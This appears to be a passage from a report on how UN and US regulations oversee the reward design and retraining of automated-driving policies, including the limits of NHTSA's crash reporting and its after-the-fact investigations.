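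These three documents call for developers to justify their methods, which in principle includes the reward, but they don't prescribe how to design it. A developer could follow them without calculating the crash rate below which its reward favours driving over staying parked. AMLAS-RL addresses the reward more directly, since its log must include the reward function, but it is a research method with no legal force.

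The United Nations vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold. For automated lane keeping, Regulation 157 requires the manufacturer to show the authority its safety evidence and management processes, and the vehicle must pass physical tests. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to assess whether a software update affects an approved system, so it applies to a retrained policy, whatever changed in training. UN negotiators have been working on broader rules for automated driving, based on a safety case.

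In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. No federal agency approves a driving policy in advance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes of automated cars, and in June 2025 it raised the damage threshold for reporting. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage, which Teoh and colleagues want it to collect by month and location.

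NHTSA can also investigate defects and oversee recalls, but it usually acts after something has gone wrong. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025 because of a media report from Atlanta. If a company lowered the crash penalty in its reward, retrained the policy and sent it to its fleet, federal rules would not generally require it to tell NHTSA, which might first learn of the change from a crash report.
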